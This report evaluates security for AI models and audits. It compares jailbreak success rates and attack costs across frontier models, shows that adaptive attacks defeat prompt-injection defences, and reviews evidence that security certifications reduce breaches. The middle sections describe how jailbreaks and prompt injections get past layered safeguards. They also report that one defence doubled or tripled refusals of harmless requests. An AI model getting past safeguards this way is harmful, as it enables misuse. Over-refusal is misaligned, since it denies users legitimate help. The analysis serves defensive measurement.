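The upper bound for clean tests applies only to random samples. FAR.AI's sample was random, but Timm and colleagues spread its 1,000 attacks about evenly over 23 core strategies. Within each strategy, they chose the other components independently, with every option equally likely. A strategy with many valid combinations therefore got about as many attacks as one with few.

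None of the 1,000 attacks tested from this even mix was a universal jailbreak, so the share of universal jailbreaks in the mix is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Spreading the tests evenly makes this bound slightly cautious, if anything. If the mix resembles the full set of more than 100 million combinations, that set could still contain about 300,000 universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5. The sample includes only about 43 attacks for each core strategy, so the bound for any one strategy is about 7%. These bounds cover only attacks that the judges would have recognised as universal.

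The 500 expert-guided attacks can't tighten the bound, because a person chose them, but they do help compare the models. Hundreds of them were universal jailbreaks for each of the two weaker models, so the set can expose a weak model. All 500 failed against Claude and GPT, which points to a real difference in strength.

OpenAI and Google have released newer models since FAR.AI's tests in July, and some of them appear in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In reports from November 2026, a single jailbreak attempt had the following chances of success:

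| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These figures are not comparable with FAR.AI's, because Gray Swan counts each successful attempt, even if the attack doesn't work on most requests in a domain. A few in every hundred attempts can still succeed against a model with no known universal jailbreak.

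Gray Swan also runs public contests, where attackers vary widely in skill. For one group of 26 models, it counted 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded, though some of the others may have given up early. The 2.8% rate therefore doesn't represent the typical participant, who never broke a model, or the best ones, who pose the main danger.

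### The same defences under static and adaptive attack

Several studies have measured how much a defence's score depends on whether the attacker can adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. The study also included a contest with over 500 participants, who broke every scenario they were given, none of which the fixed attacks broke.

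Nasr and colleagues deliberately modelled a strong attacker. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power and chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence. Their results indicate what a determined, well-funded attacker could do, and may overstate the risk from a casual one.

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) used a much weaker attacker, a small language model with ten attempts at each of 300 harmful goals. The two target models were also small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. The study compared three defences with no defence. The "self-reminder" restates the model's safety obligations, "spotlighting" marks the user's text as data that the model should not obey, and the layered defence combines both and then has the model check its own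 answer before release.

| Defence | Qwen, static | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, static | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The figures are the share of harmful goals the attacker achieved. A company using the layered defence on Qwen could accurately report that it stopped either 90% or 55% of attacks.

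The static scores were also misleading for choosing a defence. On Llama, spotlighting and the self-reminder looked equally good under static attack, but spotlighting failed almost twice as often as the self-reminder under adaptive attack.

In tests on Qwen, the layered defence cut successful attacks by 71% when the attacks were static and by 39% when they were adaptive, compared with the undefended model under the same kind of attack. That is a large loss of protection, but less than a factor of two, so the table doesn't quite support the claim by Bayoumi and colleagues that static tests show "roughly three times more protection" than the defences really provide. Adaptive attackers succeeded roughly three times as often as static ones against the two simpler defences, and more than four times as often against the layered one, but they also succeeded twice as often against the undefended model.

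Most of the attacker's gain came from having more attempts. In a sample of 100 goals on Qwen, an attacker who could not read the model's replies still achieved 41 against the layered defence, while the adaptive attacker, who could read them, achieved 48. On its first attempt, the adaptive attacker did about as well as the static test. A static test with one attempt per goal therefore misses much of the danger, even from attackers who cannot learn from the model's replies.

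Other studies found smaller differences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reported the success rate of the most successful attack against each of several prompt-injection defences. On one small model, these rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, the averages differed by 11.5 percentage points.

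In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), the share of attacks that the defended system resisted fell from 94% to 87%, so the share that succeeded roughly doubled, from 6% to 13%. The successful attacks changed the task or the format of an answer, for example by getting the system to write a haiku, but none gained control over the system's own instructions. The attacker was another language model, so a skilled person might have done better.

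*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on more than 20,000 adaptive attacks against nine set-ups in which a model had to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it. It let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Recognising a known secret is probably much easier for software than recognising dangerous advice, so this success may not carry over to jailbreaks. The formula for clean tests doesn't apply to these 15,000 attacks, because the attacker based later attacks on earlier results.

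### Searching for the worst cases

An auditor who can retrain a model has another way to look for weak points. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) presents such a method for image classifiers, models that assign a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. An attacker can sometimes change the label by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers usually report the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under such attacks. Because this is an average, a good score can hide some images that are extremely easy to attack.

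Jung and Szyller plant weak points and then test them:

1. They train a reference model and use it to find training images that a small change is likely to push across the line between two labels.
2. They give each of these images, called canaries, the most plausible wrong label.
3. They train the defended model on the altered data and check which of the wrong labels it has learned.
4. They try to restore the correct label with a small change to the image. The smaller the change they need, the more fragile the model is at that point.

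In the main experiments, the canaries made up 1% or 5% of the training images. The results for 1% were:

| Defence | Correct labels under ordinary attack | Ordinary attack success | Canaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 51% | 37% | 91% |
| MART | 53% | 35% | 89% |
| TRADES | 50% | 39% | 64% |

The three defences have almost the same usual scores, shown in the first two columns, but they differ clearly on the canaries. The changes that restored the canaries were often tiny. Under the Madry defence, half the change that the test allowed was enough to restore 61% of them.

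Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the label. Jung and Szyller tested two of these and never broke a guarantee. But the guarantees were weaker for canaries than for ordinary images, covering changes only about a seventh as large under one defence and a fifth as large under the other. Under the second defence, about 5% of the canaries had no useful guarantee.

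The difference between 37% and 91% overstates what an attacker would gain. The 37% figure is for ordinary attacks, which push the model from a right answer to a wrong one, while the 91% figure is for restoring canaries, which pushes it from a planted mistake back to the right answer. Planted mistakes may be easy to undo because many similar, correctly labelled images also support the right answer. The 91% figure also covers only the canaries whose wrong labels the model had learned, about two-thirds of them under the Madry defence.

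Other evidence also suggests that averages hide bad worst cases. Talluri, testing his own tool, found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between the average and worst-case robustness of leading image classifiers. He also cites a study in which 16 classifiers did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging of nine attacks.

Canaries are hard to use in a routine security audit because the auditor needs the training data and has to train the model at least once more. Few companies would allow this, and it would be very expensive for a large language model. The test also depends on the models learning the canaries' wrong labels. On ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, they learned fewer than 15% of them.

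### Layers and costs

Companies that defend AI models can reasonably reply to these results that no safeguard stops everything, but several together can make an attack slow and expensive. Bayoumi and colleagues aimed for this with their layered defence and did not expect to prevent attacks outright.

Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, broke the safeguards of every model they tried. But for some models, the time they needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Models' capability explained only about 10% of the differences in their resistance, so the improvement seems to come from work on safeguards. Timm and colleagues likewise attribute the strongest results on their leaderboard to more than a year of work on layered defences. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, had been fairly pessimistic about such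 defences until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

Layers of defence help most when they fail on different attacks. Two layers that each let through one attack in ten will together let through one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but the second adds nothing if both miss the same attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues found that defences acting on the user's message overlapped heavily. On Qwen, 73% of the attacker's goals that succeeded against spotlighting also succeeded against the self-reminder. Under static attack, combining the two reduced the success rate only from 20.3% to 18.3%, while adding the check on the answer reduced it to 9.7%. An auditor who only counts safeguards would give the second and third layers equal credit.

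The layered defence also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On a set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, Qwen's refusal rate rose from 10% to 20%, and Llama's from 8% to 26%. Ordinary requests would trigger far fewer refusals, because the test requests were written to be confusing.

If the aim is to raise an attacker's costs, testers can report the cost directly. FAR.AI's $58 for Grok 4.5 is the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also calculated a more elaborate estimate for an attacker who tries each jailbreak on a few requests, drops the weak ones, and pays for a thorough test of the rest. It counts near-duplicate jailbreaks as less than one each. By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok costs between $102 and $206, depending on the domain, and one for Gemini between $307 and $581. If the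 attacker skips the quick first check, the ranges rise to $719–$954 and $1,900–$6,200. (None of these ranges include biology, where the search found nothing.)

The models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions the team tried. The dollar amounts are much less certain, and so are comparisons between domains. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24, but in the more elaborate estimate cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains. The post's $58 figure is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, although the post says the attack worked "across every domain we tested". The team found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

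The figure of over $14,000 for Claude and GPT is a statistical lower limit. It is the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak if such jailbreaks are as common as they could plausibly be, given that the search found none. The true cost could be far higher, or infinite if no such jailbreak exists. The technical report gives the same figure, $14,200, wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology, so the figure can't show which of these models is best defended.

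All these estimates cover only the fees for using the models. They leave out the attacker's time, the work of building a toolkit like FAR.AI's, and the chance that a provider notices the attempts and closes the account. The real cost is therefore higher for most attackers, although an adaptive attacker might find a jailbreak for less.

Cost also doesn't measure how much harm a jailbreak makes possible. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to grade each jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope, and how easy it is to deploy. FAR.AI's test covers scope and, through its cost estimates, the effort of finding an attack, but not the capability the attacker gains.

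Even a high attack cost may not protect a product with many users, because the attacker pays to develop the attack only once. Suppose a prompt injection that works on an email assistant costs $14,000 to develop. Few people would spend that much to read one stranger's mail, but if the same message works on all 10,000 of the assistant's users, the cost is $1.40 per mailbox.

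## Surveys and breach records

A customer comparing AI products would like to know whether audited ones are breached less often. Answering this requires records of which systems auditors examined and which ones attackers later got into. Both records are poor for AI, and most of the useful evidence comes from older certificates for ordinary computer systems.

### How much AI companies audit

IANS, which sells research and advice to chief information security officers (CISOs), worked with the recruitment firm Artico Search to survey 113 CISOs. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports that 60% "maintain a formal register of approved AI tools" and 23% "periodically audit or recertify their AI inventory".

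Neither figure measures the share of AI systems that have had a security audit. A company can audit its inventory by checking once a year that every listed tool still has an owner, without testing any of the tools. A register of approved tools also leaves out those that staff use without permission, and only 29% of the CISOs said they regularly review logs for signs of AI use. Many companies therefore can't calculate a pass rate for all their AI systems.

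With 113 respondents, the margin of error is about nine percentage points for the 60% figure and eight for the 23% figure, even if the sample was random, but the gap between them is too large to be due to chance.

In the same survey, 66% of respondents had a separate AI policy and 61% were aligning with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but only 19% had defences that detect prompt injection, and about 71% had not yet run adversarial tests on their AI systems. If the same people answered all these questions, at least 42% were aligning with NIST's framework without defences that detect prompt injection.

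Other surveys found similar gaps. IBM's 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach Report* found that 34% of organisations with AI governance policies regularly audited for unsanctioned AI. ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, found that 71% of organisations had not run AI incident response exercises (reported in Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*). In a European poll by ISACA (2026), 59% of respondents didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident.

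All three sponsors benefit if readers worry about these gaps. IANS uses its figures to promote a longer report, IBM sells AI governance software, and ISACA sells training and credentials. But respondents are normally tempted to make their organisations look better than they are, so an admission that they haven't tested something is more believable than a claim that they have.

### Where the BSI and IBM figures come from

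Mills's *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (November 2026) combines several alarming statistics. The 75% comes from BSI's *The cost of AI failure*, published in October. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) repeats it and also reports that only 38% of organisations have an AI governance programme. Both figures probably come from the poll BSI conducted for this research, which covered 1,287 business leaders in nine markets and seven sectors.

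The 75% is the share of organisations that had "an AI failure in the last year". Some AI failures, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, are not clearly security breaches. BSI also certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, so it earns money when companies decide their AI needs better governance.

The failure figure could be too low as well as too high. In 2025, only 32% of organisations had a process for logging problems with AI tools, according to the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *BSI warns of AI governance crisis*. A leader whose company keeps no log may not hear about a failure. Companies seem to be setting up more of these processes. According to BSI (2026), the share with an AI governance programme rose from 24% in 2025 to 38% a year later. Some of that rise could come from asking different people, since the earlier research used two polls of over 850 leaders.

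Mills also writes that 21% of organisations had a breach involving an AI model or application, and that 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. Both numbers come from IBM's 2026 *Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The report studied 602 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). The 21% is therefore about 126 of these breached organisations, not a fifth of all companies.

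The 92% is evidence for access controls only if a smaller share of companies without an AI breach lack them. If that share is also 92%, the figure shows no connection. If it is 60%, the odds of an AI breach are about 7.7 times as high without the controls as with them. If it is 86%, the odds are only 1.9 times as high. The 86% figure may be closer to the truth, because only 14% of organisations in the IANS survey included accounts used by software, such as AI agents, in their access reviews. But IBM asked a different question, and only about ten organisations in its sample had an AI breach despite proper controls, so even a good comparison figure would give a rough answer.

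### Incident rates from 30% to 98%

*Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (IBM, 2026) reports another survey that IBM commissioned, in which 80% of executives said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders. The survey covered 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026). Of the organisations with such an incident, 40% changed their AI governance policy or framework in response.

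Other surveys found very different rates. Economist Enterprise (2026) surveyed more than 800 people with support from Rubrik, a data-security company. Smart Industry's *AI ‘governance gap’ persists across industries as security incidents continue to rise* covers a survey by Kiteworks, which sells software for exchanging sensitive data. Business Today's *AI Governance Gap* (2026) reports the lowest rate.

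| Source | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Economist Enterprise | A disruptive incident involving an AI agent | 98% |
| IBM | An AI incident that reached the board or senior leaders in the past year | 80% |
| BSI | An AI failure in the past year | 75% |
| Smart Industry | An AI-related incident, among organisations that had deployed AI | Almost two-thirds |
| Business Today | A major AI-related security incident in the past year | Nearly one-third |

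The wording probably explains much of the spread, because far more incidents count as "disruptive" than as both "major" and "security" incidents. The choice of respondents also affects the rate. Only 64% of the organisations in the Kiteworks survey had deployed AI, so the incident rate among all its respondents was about 42%.

These figures don't describe businesses in general. If the UK is at all typical, most businesses don't use AI. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used it, as did 49% of those with 250 or more.

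Respondents may also hide problems, or not know about them. Palmer (2026), in *75% of Firms Deploy Vulnerable Code Amid Pressure on CISOs*, reports that nearly all CISOs surveyed by Checkmarx had felt pressure to suppress or delay compliance-related security issues in code. Markovic (2026), in *Cybersecurity attention fades within months after a breach*, describes a ManageEngine survey in which fear of blame affected how companies handled incidents. Checkmarx sells code-scanning tools and ManageEngine sells IT management software, so both have a commercial interest in publishing such results. But if the pressure is real, it would distort both breach records and audit evidence, because auditors depend on the same staff to list the incidents.

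### What 87% of security managers said about fast certification

Tarre (2026), in *UK cybersecurity managers doubt fast-track certification*, reports a widely repeated survey in which 87% of 251 UK cybersecurity managers believed that the speed of certification "affects its credibility". TechRadar, which attributes the survey to IO (formerly ISMS.online), titled its article *87% of cybersecurity managers say quick compliance programs are actually increasing risk*, but the managers didn't say that fast certification increases risk. A manager who thinks that a quick certificate shows a company was well prepared would also have agreed that speed affects credibility.

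IO sells a platform for managing compliance and competes with companies that promise faster certificates. In press text published in Sims's *Speed-focused compliance certification "undermines credibility"*, IO criticises software platforms that treat certification as a one-time documentation exercise. ISMS.online's *The compliance confidence gap* offers the full report as a guide to building a compliance programme.

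Some of the minor findings are more informative. Only 21% chose the statement that certificates may somewhat reflect how well controls work at the time of the audit but can quickly become outdated, and 31% named continuous monitoring as the best indicator of resilience. These are still opinions, and nobody compared the breach records of companies certified quickly with those of companies certified slowly. Security managers can also be too optimistic about their own work. Rowe reports in *Confidence and reality* that 97% of UK and US security leaders in another IO survey were confident in their response to breaches.

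### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme, provides some of the best-known evidence that certified organisations have fewer incidents. It requires five basic technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt security updates, limits on user access, and protection against malware. These controls are meant to stop the most common threats, according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* (2023). At the basic level, the organisation completes a self-assessment that a certification body checks. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the systems.

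The government says that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance than organisations without them.

Insurance claims are a better outcome measure than most, because an insurer examines a claim before deciding whether to pay, whereas survey respondents decide for themselves what counts as an incident. But many breaches never lead to a claim. The loss may be too small, or the company may not want its premium to rise.

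The bigger difficulty is that careful companies are more likely to get a certificate, and they would probably have fewer breaches even without one. Suppose careful companies have a 5% chance of a breach each year, careless ones have a 20% chance, and the certificate makes no difference. If 80% of certified companies are careful but only 30% of the others are, the breach rate will be 8% for certified companies and 15.5% for the others, and the certificate will appear to cut breaches by almost half.

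In the example, selection of this kind could never produce a gap of more than 75%, because careless companies are only four times as likely to be breached as careful ones. Selection alone could explain a 92% gap only if the most claim-prone kind of company claimed at least 12.5 times as often as the least claim-prone. Differences in carefulness alone seem unlikely to be that large, but differences in size, industry and insurance cover might add up to it.

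Size is a particular concern because larger companies attract more attacks and have more systems to defend. In the government's 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey, 43% of all UK businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 74% of large ones. Small organisations that certify their whole business under Cyber Essentials can also receive free cyber insurance. If the 92% figure includes those policies, it partly compares small organisations that were given insurance, and may forget they have it, with others that bought it, perhaps because they expected to need it.

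A fair test would compare companies of similar size in the same industry, with the same policy, before and after certification. Cyber Essentials is large enough to make this possible. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the scheme issued a record 61,430 certificates in a year, 20% more than the year before. The UK has more than five million businesses, so there are plenty of uncertified companies to use for comparison.

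### HITRUST's low breach rate

HITRUST, a US organisation whose security certificates are common in healthcare, publishes breach rates for the systems it certifies. Its 2024 *Trust Report* stated that 0.64% of certified environments had a breach over 2022 and 2023 combined. The 2025 edition gave a rate of 0.59% for 2024 alone.

These rates are low, but they count environments (the particular systems a certificate covers), while most breach surveys count companies. A company with 20 environments, each with an independent 0.59% chance of a breach, has about an 11% chance that at least one will be breached. An attacker might also get in through a part of the company outside the certificate's scope, and HITRUST could correctly leave that breach out of its count.

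HITRUST has no comparison group of similar uncertified environments. Its certification is demanding and expensive, so companies that get it probably had better security to begin with. HITRUST also sells the certification and relies on its customers to report their breaches.

Better monitoring can bias a comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose certified companies have a true breach rate of 10% and detect 80% of their breaches, while uncertified companies have a true rate of 20% and detect 40%. Both groups will report a rate of 8%, even though certified companies are breached half as often. This matters for AI because auditors look for logging and monitoring, among other controls, and a company that logs no prompts may never discover a prompt injection.

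### Payment cards and the verdict after a breach

Companies that handle payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). In its 2015 compliance report, Verizon stated that none of the companies whose card breaches it had investigated in the previous ten years was fully compliant at the time of the breach. By comparison, about 20% of the companies it assessed between annual audits in 2014 were fully compliant.

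Chance can't easily explain this difference. If breached companies were as likely to be compliant as the others, the probability of finding no compliant company among even 20 of them would be about 1%. But the two groups were examined differently. Investigators arriving after a breach know that something failed, and they search until they find out what. The standard has hundreds of detailed requirements, so they will nearly always find at least one that the company had not met.

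Heartland Payment Systems, a US card processor, passed its PCI DSS assessment in 2008. After it disclosed a very large breach in January 2009, Visa removed it from its list of compliant companies. A Visa executive said that nobody had yet found a breached company to be compliant when the breach occurred. If a breach is enough to make examiners reverse a pass, breach records can hardly disprove the claim that compliant companies don't get breached.

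The breach record of compliant organisations depends heavily on who judges compliance. In a 2011 survey, the Ponemon Institute asked 670 IT and security staff in the US and at multinational companies whether their organisations complied with PCI DSS and whether they had lost card data. Of the compliant organisations, 64% reported no breach of card data in the previous two years, compared with 38% of the others. But 36% of the compliant organisations had had a breach, whereas Verizon's investigators had never found a breached company that was compliant. Many of the organisations in the Ponemon survey would probably have lost their compliant status if an investigator had examined them.

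The survey also leaves the order of events unclear. A breach can lead an organisation to discover that it doesn't comply, and it is then counted as non-compliant. Imperva, which sells data security products, sponsored the study.

In Verizon's report, only 28.6% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing an assessment, a finding that is less exposed to hindsight. A certificate that was accurate on the day of the audit can therefore be misleading for most of the time that customers rely on it. To avoid hindsight bias, researchers should use the audit result as it stood before the breach, even if it was later withdrawn.

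### When a lax certificate attracts the wrong companies

In the examples so far, selection has made certificates look better than they are, because careful companies seek them. Selection can also work the other way, when less trustworthy companies are the ones seeking certificates. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) examines privacy seals, the badges that websites display to reassure visitors. A site with something to hide has more to gain from a badge, and it can easily get one if the certifier checks very little.

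Edelman compared about 900 sites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, with more than half a million popular sites that it had not certified. He measured trustworthiness using SiteAdvisor, a service that tested whether sites spread unwanted software or sent spam to people who signed up. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the uncertified ones. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. It did not appear among sites certified by BBBOnLine, a competing programme with a slower and more demanding process.

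Edelman measured how sites treated their visitors, not whether attackers had broken into them, so the figures don't show that certified companies have worse security. The seals were also much easier to get than a SOC 2 report. But the same incentive applies to security audits. An unknown start-up needs a certificate more than a famous company does, and if it can choose its auditor, a lenient one is cheaper and less likely to find problems. The more auditors compete on speed and price, the less a buyer can assume that a certified company is more careful than an uncertified one.

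### Hospitals before and after they attested

Researchers can reduce selection bias by following the same organisations over time. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2018) did this for US hospitals that attested to meeting federal standards for using electronic health records. The standards included some security requirements, such as analysing risks to patient data.

Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that had attested with similar ones that had not, then compared the change in breaches between the two groups. This removes the effect of any difference between the groups that stays the same over time, such as one group always having been more careful.

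Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but did not improve further the following year. Accidental breaches by staff first rose and later fell. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

The early rise in accidental breaches might mean that staff made more mistakes with unfamiliar systems, or that hospitals got better at noticing them. The method can't distinguish between these explanations or rule out that hospitals attested while they were improving their security for other reasons. It still provides considerably stronger evidence than a single comparison of certified and uncertified organisations. The results suggest that a certification programme can help against some threats for a while and have no effect on others, a difference that an overall breach rate would not show.

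### Basic controls against common attacks

The strongest case for security audits is that some of the basic controls they check work very well. Researchers can test a control much more directly than they can test a certificate.

*Basic Cyber Hygiene: Does It Work?* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) assessed the five Cyber Essentials controls against 200 known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet with widely available tools. In the networks of small and medium-sized companies, the controls fully stopped about two-thirds of the attacks and partly stopped nearly all the rest. The attacks used published flaws, which timely updates can fix, but updates don't help against flaws that nobody has reported.

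A 2019 study by Google and university researchers examined attempts to take over Google accounts. Google sometimes asks people who log in from an unfamiliar device for further proof of identity. Codes sent by text message blocked all the automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted attacks. Prompts on a trusted phone blocked 90% of the targeted attacks, and physical security keys blocked all of them. Text-message codes failed six times as often against targeted attacks as against bulk phishing.

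Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?*, found that requiring a second proof of identity reduced the risk of a compromised account by 99.22% among Microsoft's business customers. When the attacker had the password, the reduction was 98.56%. The study was observational, and most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the feature. But the mechanism is easy to understand, because an attacker can't get in with the password alone.

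Multifactor authentication can benefit a whole company far less than it benefits a single account. In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to a questionnaire about their security controls with their insurance claims. Companies that used multifactor authentication for all remote logins, administrator accounts and sensitive data were only 1.4 times less likely to have a cyber incident. A company may protect 99 accounts and be breached through the hundredth, or through unpatched software that requires no login. The most effective measure in the study was hardening, which means removing unnecessary features and tightening settings. Companies that did this were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. These figures have the same selection problem as those for Cyber Essentials, since a company that hardens its systems probably has other good security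 practices too.

Many AI breaches start with the ordinary weaknesses that these controls address. If an attacker steals an engineer's password to reach a model's training data, multi-factor authentication protects the data as well as it would protect a payroll file. An audit that leads a company to turn it on for every account makes the company safer, regardless of how well the certificate indicates security. Defenses against prompt injection have no comparable record of success in use.

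### The missing record for AI systems

No public dataset appears to link the results of AI security audits to later incidents. Companies rarely publish full audit reports, and incident databases generally start from news coverage, which seldom mentions whether anyone had audited the system.

Incident counts are also hard to interpret. Mills reports that the AI Incident Database added 179 incident numbers between August and October 2026, but this can't be converted into a rate without knowing how many AI systems were in use. Some database entries aren't single events. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, summarises a survey by the security company Bitdefender. The monitor classed the survey as an incident because 59.2% of respondents reported AI-driven social engineering attacks.

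A useful dataset would have to begin with the audits and follow the systems forward. For each system, it would need to record:

- the version, scope and date of the audit, and the result of each control or attack test before any incident occurred
- audits that the company failed, abandoned or kept private
- the system's users, data and permissions, along with the company's size and industry
- every security incident, including its date, how the attacker got in, and how the company found out
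- later changes to the model or its safeguards
- the same information for similar systems that nobody audited

The attacker's route matters because a breach through a stolen password is little evidence of the quality of an adversarial test. Recording how the company discovered the breach would help researchers distinguish better detection from worse security. Without failed audits, the dataset would contain only systems that passed, and researchers could not check whether passing made a difference.

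A study comparing breach rates in audited and unaudited systems would also need to be large. Suppose 2% of unaudited systems have a serious breach each year, and audits cut this to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 systems in each group for a year. If the rates were 20% and 10%, they would need only about 200 in each group. Counting minor incidents would raise the rates, but companies are least consistent about reporting those.

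HITRUST certifies AI systems and collects breach reports from its customers, but it would still need an uncertified group for comparison. Insurers may be better placed because they ask about controls before they issue a policy, cover companies with and without certificates, and learn about the losses that lead to claims. Marsh McLennan has shown that a broker can match records of conventional controls to records of losses. To do the same for AI, insurers would have to ask which systems a company runs, who audited them and what share of attacks succeeded. Many of the CISOs in the IANS survey could not yet answer the last question.

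## The fabricated-audit allegations against Delve

Anyone who compares the breach records of audited and unaudited companies assumes the audits took place. In March 2026, an anonymous writer alleged that the software company Delve had helped hundreds of customers pass security audits without anyone really examining their controls. Delve denies this, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on it.

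### What Delve sold

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits and comply with privacy laws. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* reports more than 1,700 customers. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* puts the company's valuation at $300 million and names AI companies such as Wispr Flow and 11x among its clients. Many start-ups need a SOC 2 report before a larger company will buy from them, and Delve promised to get them one quickly.

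In a normal SOC 2 examination, the customer runs the controls, the software collects records and may supply templates, and the auditor tests the controls and forms an opinion. In *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, published in the Journal of Accountancy, Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, explains that US state law reserves the auditor's role for licensed accountants. She adds that a SOC 2 report is meant to provide the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts.

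Outsiders often confuse these roles. The introduction to an article by Chio, who runs the software company Coverbase, calls Delve a "SOC 2 auditor", though Delve says it is not one.

### What the anonymous post alleged

In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) claims to have worked for one of Delve's customers. In December 2025, hundreds of customers received an email about a publicly accessible spreadsheet that linked to their draft audit reports. DeepDelver then compared notes with people at other customers.

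DeepDelver alleges that Delve's forms came with evidence already filled in, including board minutes, ten standard risks and responses to three imaginary security incidents, and that customers only had to accept it. DeepDelver admits that their own company submitted minutes of a board meeting that never happened. They also allege that Delve marked training, background checks and laptop security as complete for employees who had done none of them.

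The default board minutes, which DeepDelver reproduces, are mostly a list of agenda items, with blanks for action items and the date of the next meeting. A company could fill them in as an honest record of a meeting it held, or submit an almost identical document without having met. An auditor would have to ask a director or look for the calendar invitation to find out whether the meeting took place.

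DeepDelver also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions. Some drafts contained the auditor's opinion, tests and results before the customer had described its system. One draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number inside. DeepDelver says Delve told their company that it had never failed an audit and that auditors had never flagged a problem with its process.

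DeepDelver has a reason to blame Delve, because their own company gave its customers false information about its security. They are also anonymous, which makes their personal account hard to check. The leaked drafts are better evidence, since other people can download and search them.

### What the leaked drafts show

The leak contained 575 files. DeepDelver set aside 81 forms for ISO/IEC 27001, which left 494 SOC 2 drafts, 259 of them for Type 2 reports. They then searched the drafts for specific text.

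| Text | Drafts that contain it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence about software that scans laptops | 493 of 494 | 99.8% |
| An ungrammatical sentence about security policies | 492 of 494 | 99.6% |
| Statements that the same four controls could not be tested | 259 of 259 (Type 2 only) | 100% |

The two sentences come from the description of the company's system, where templates are common. They may still be false, and DeepDelver says their company never installed the scanning software. The statements about the four controls are more troubling because they are test results, which the auditor is supposed to write.

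The four controls cover handling security incidents, announcing major staff changes, holding cyber insurance and deleting the data of customers who leave. Every Type 2 draft said the auditor could not test these controls because no relevant event had occurred. The result for security incidents was missing the same word in every draft.

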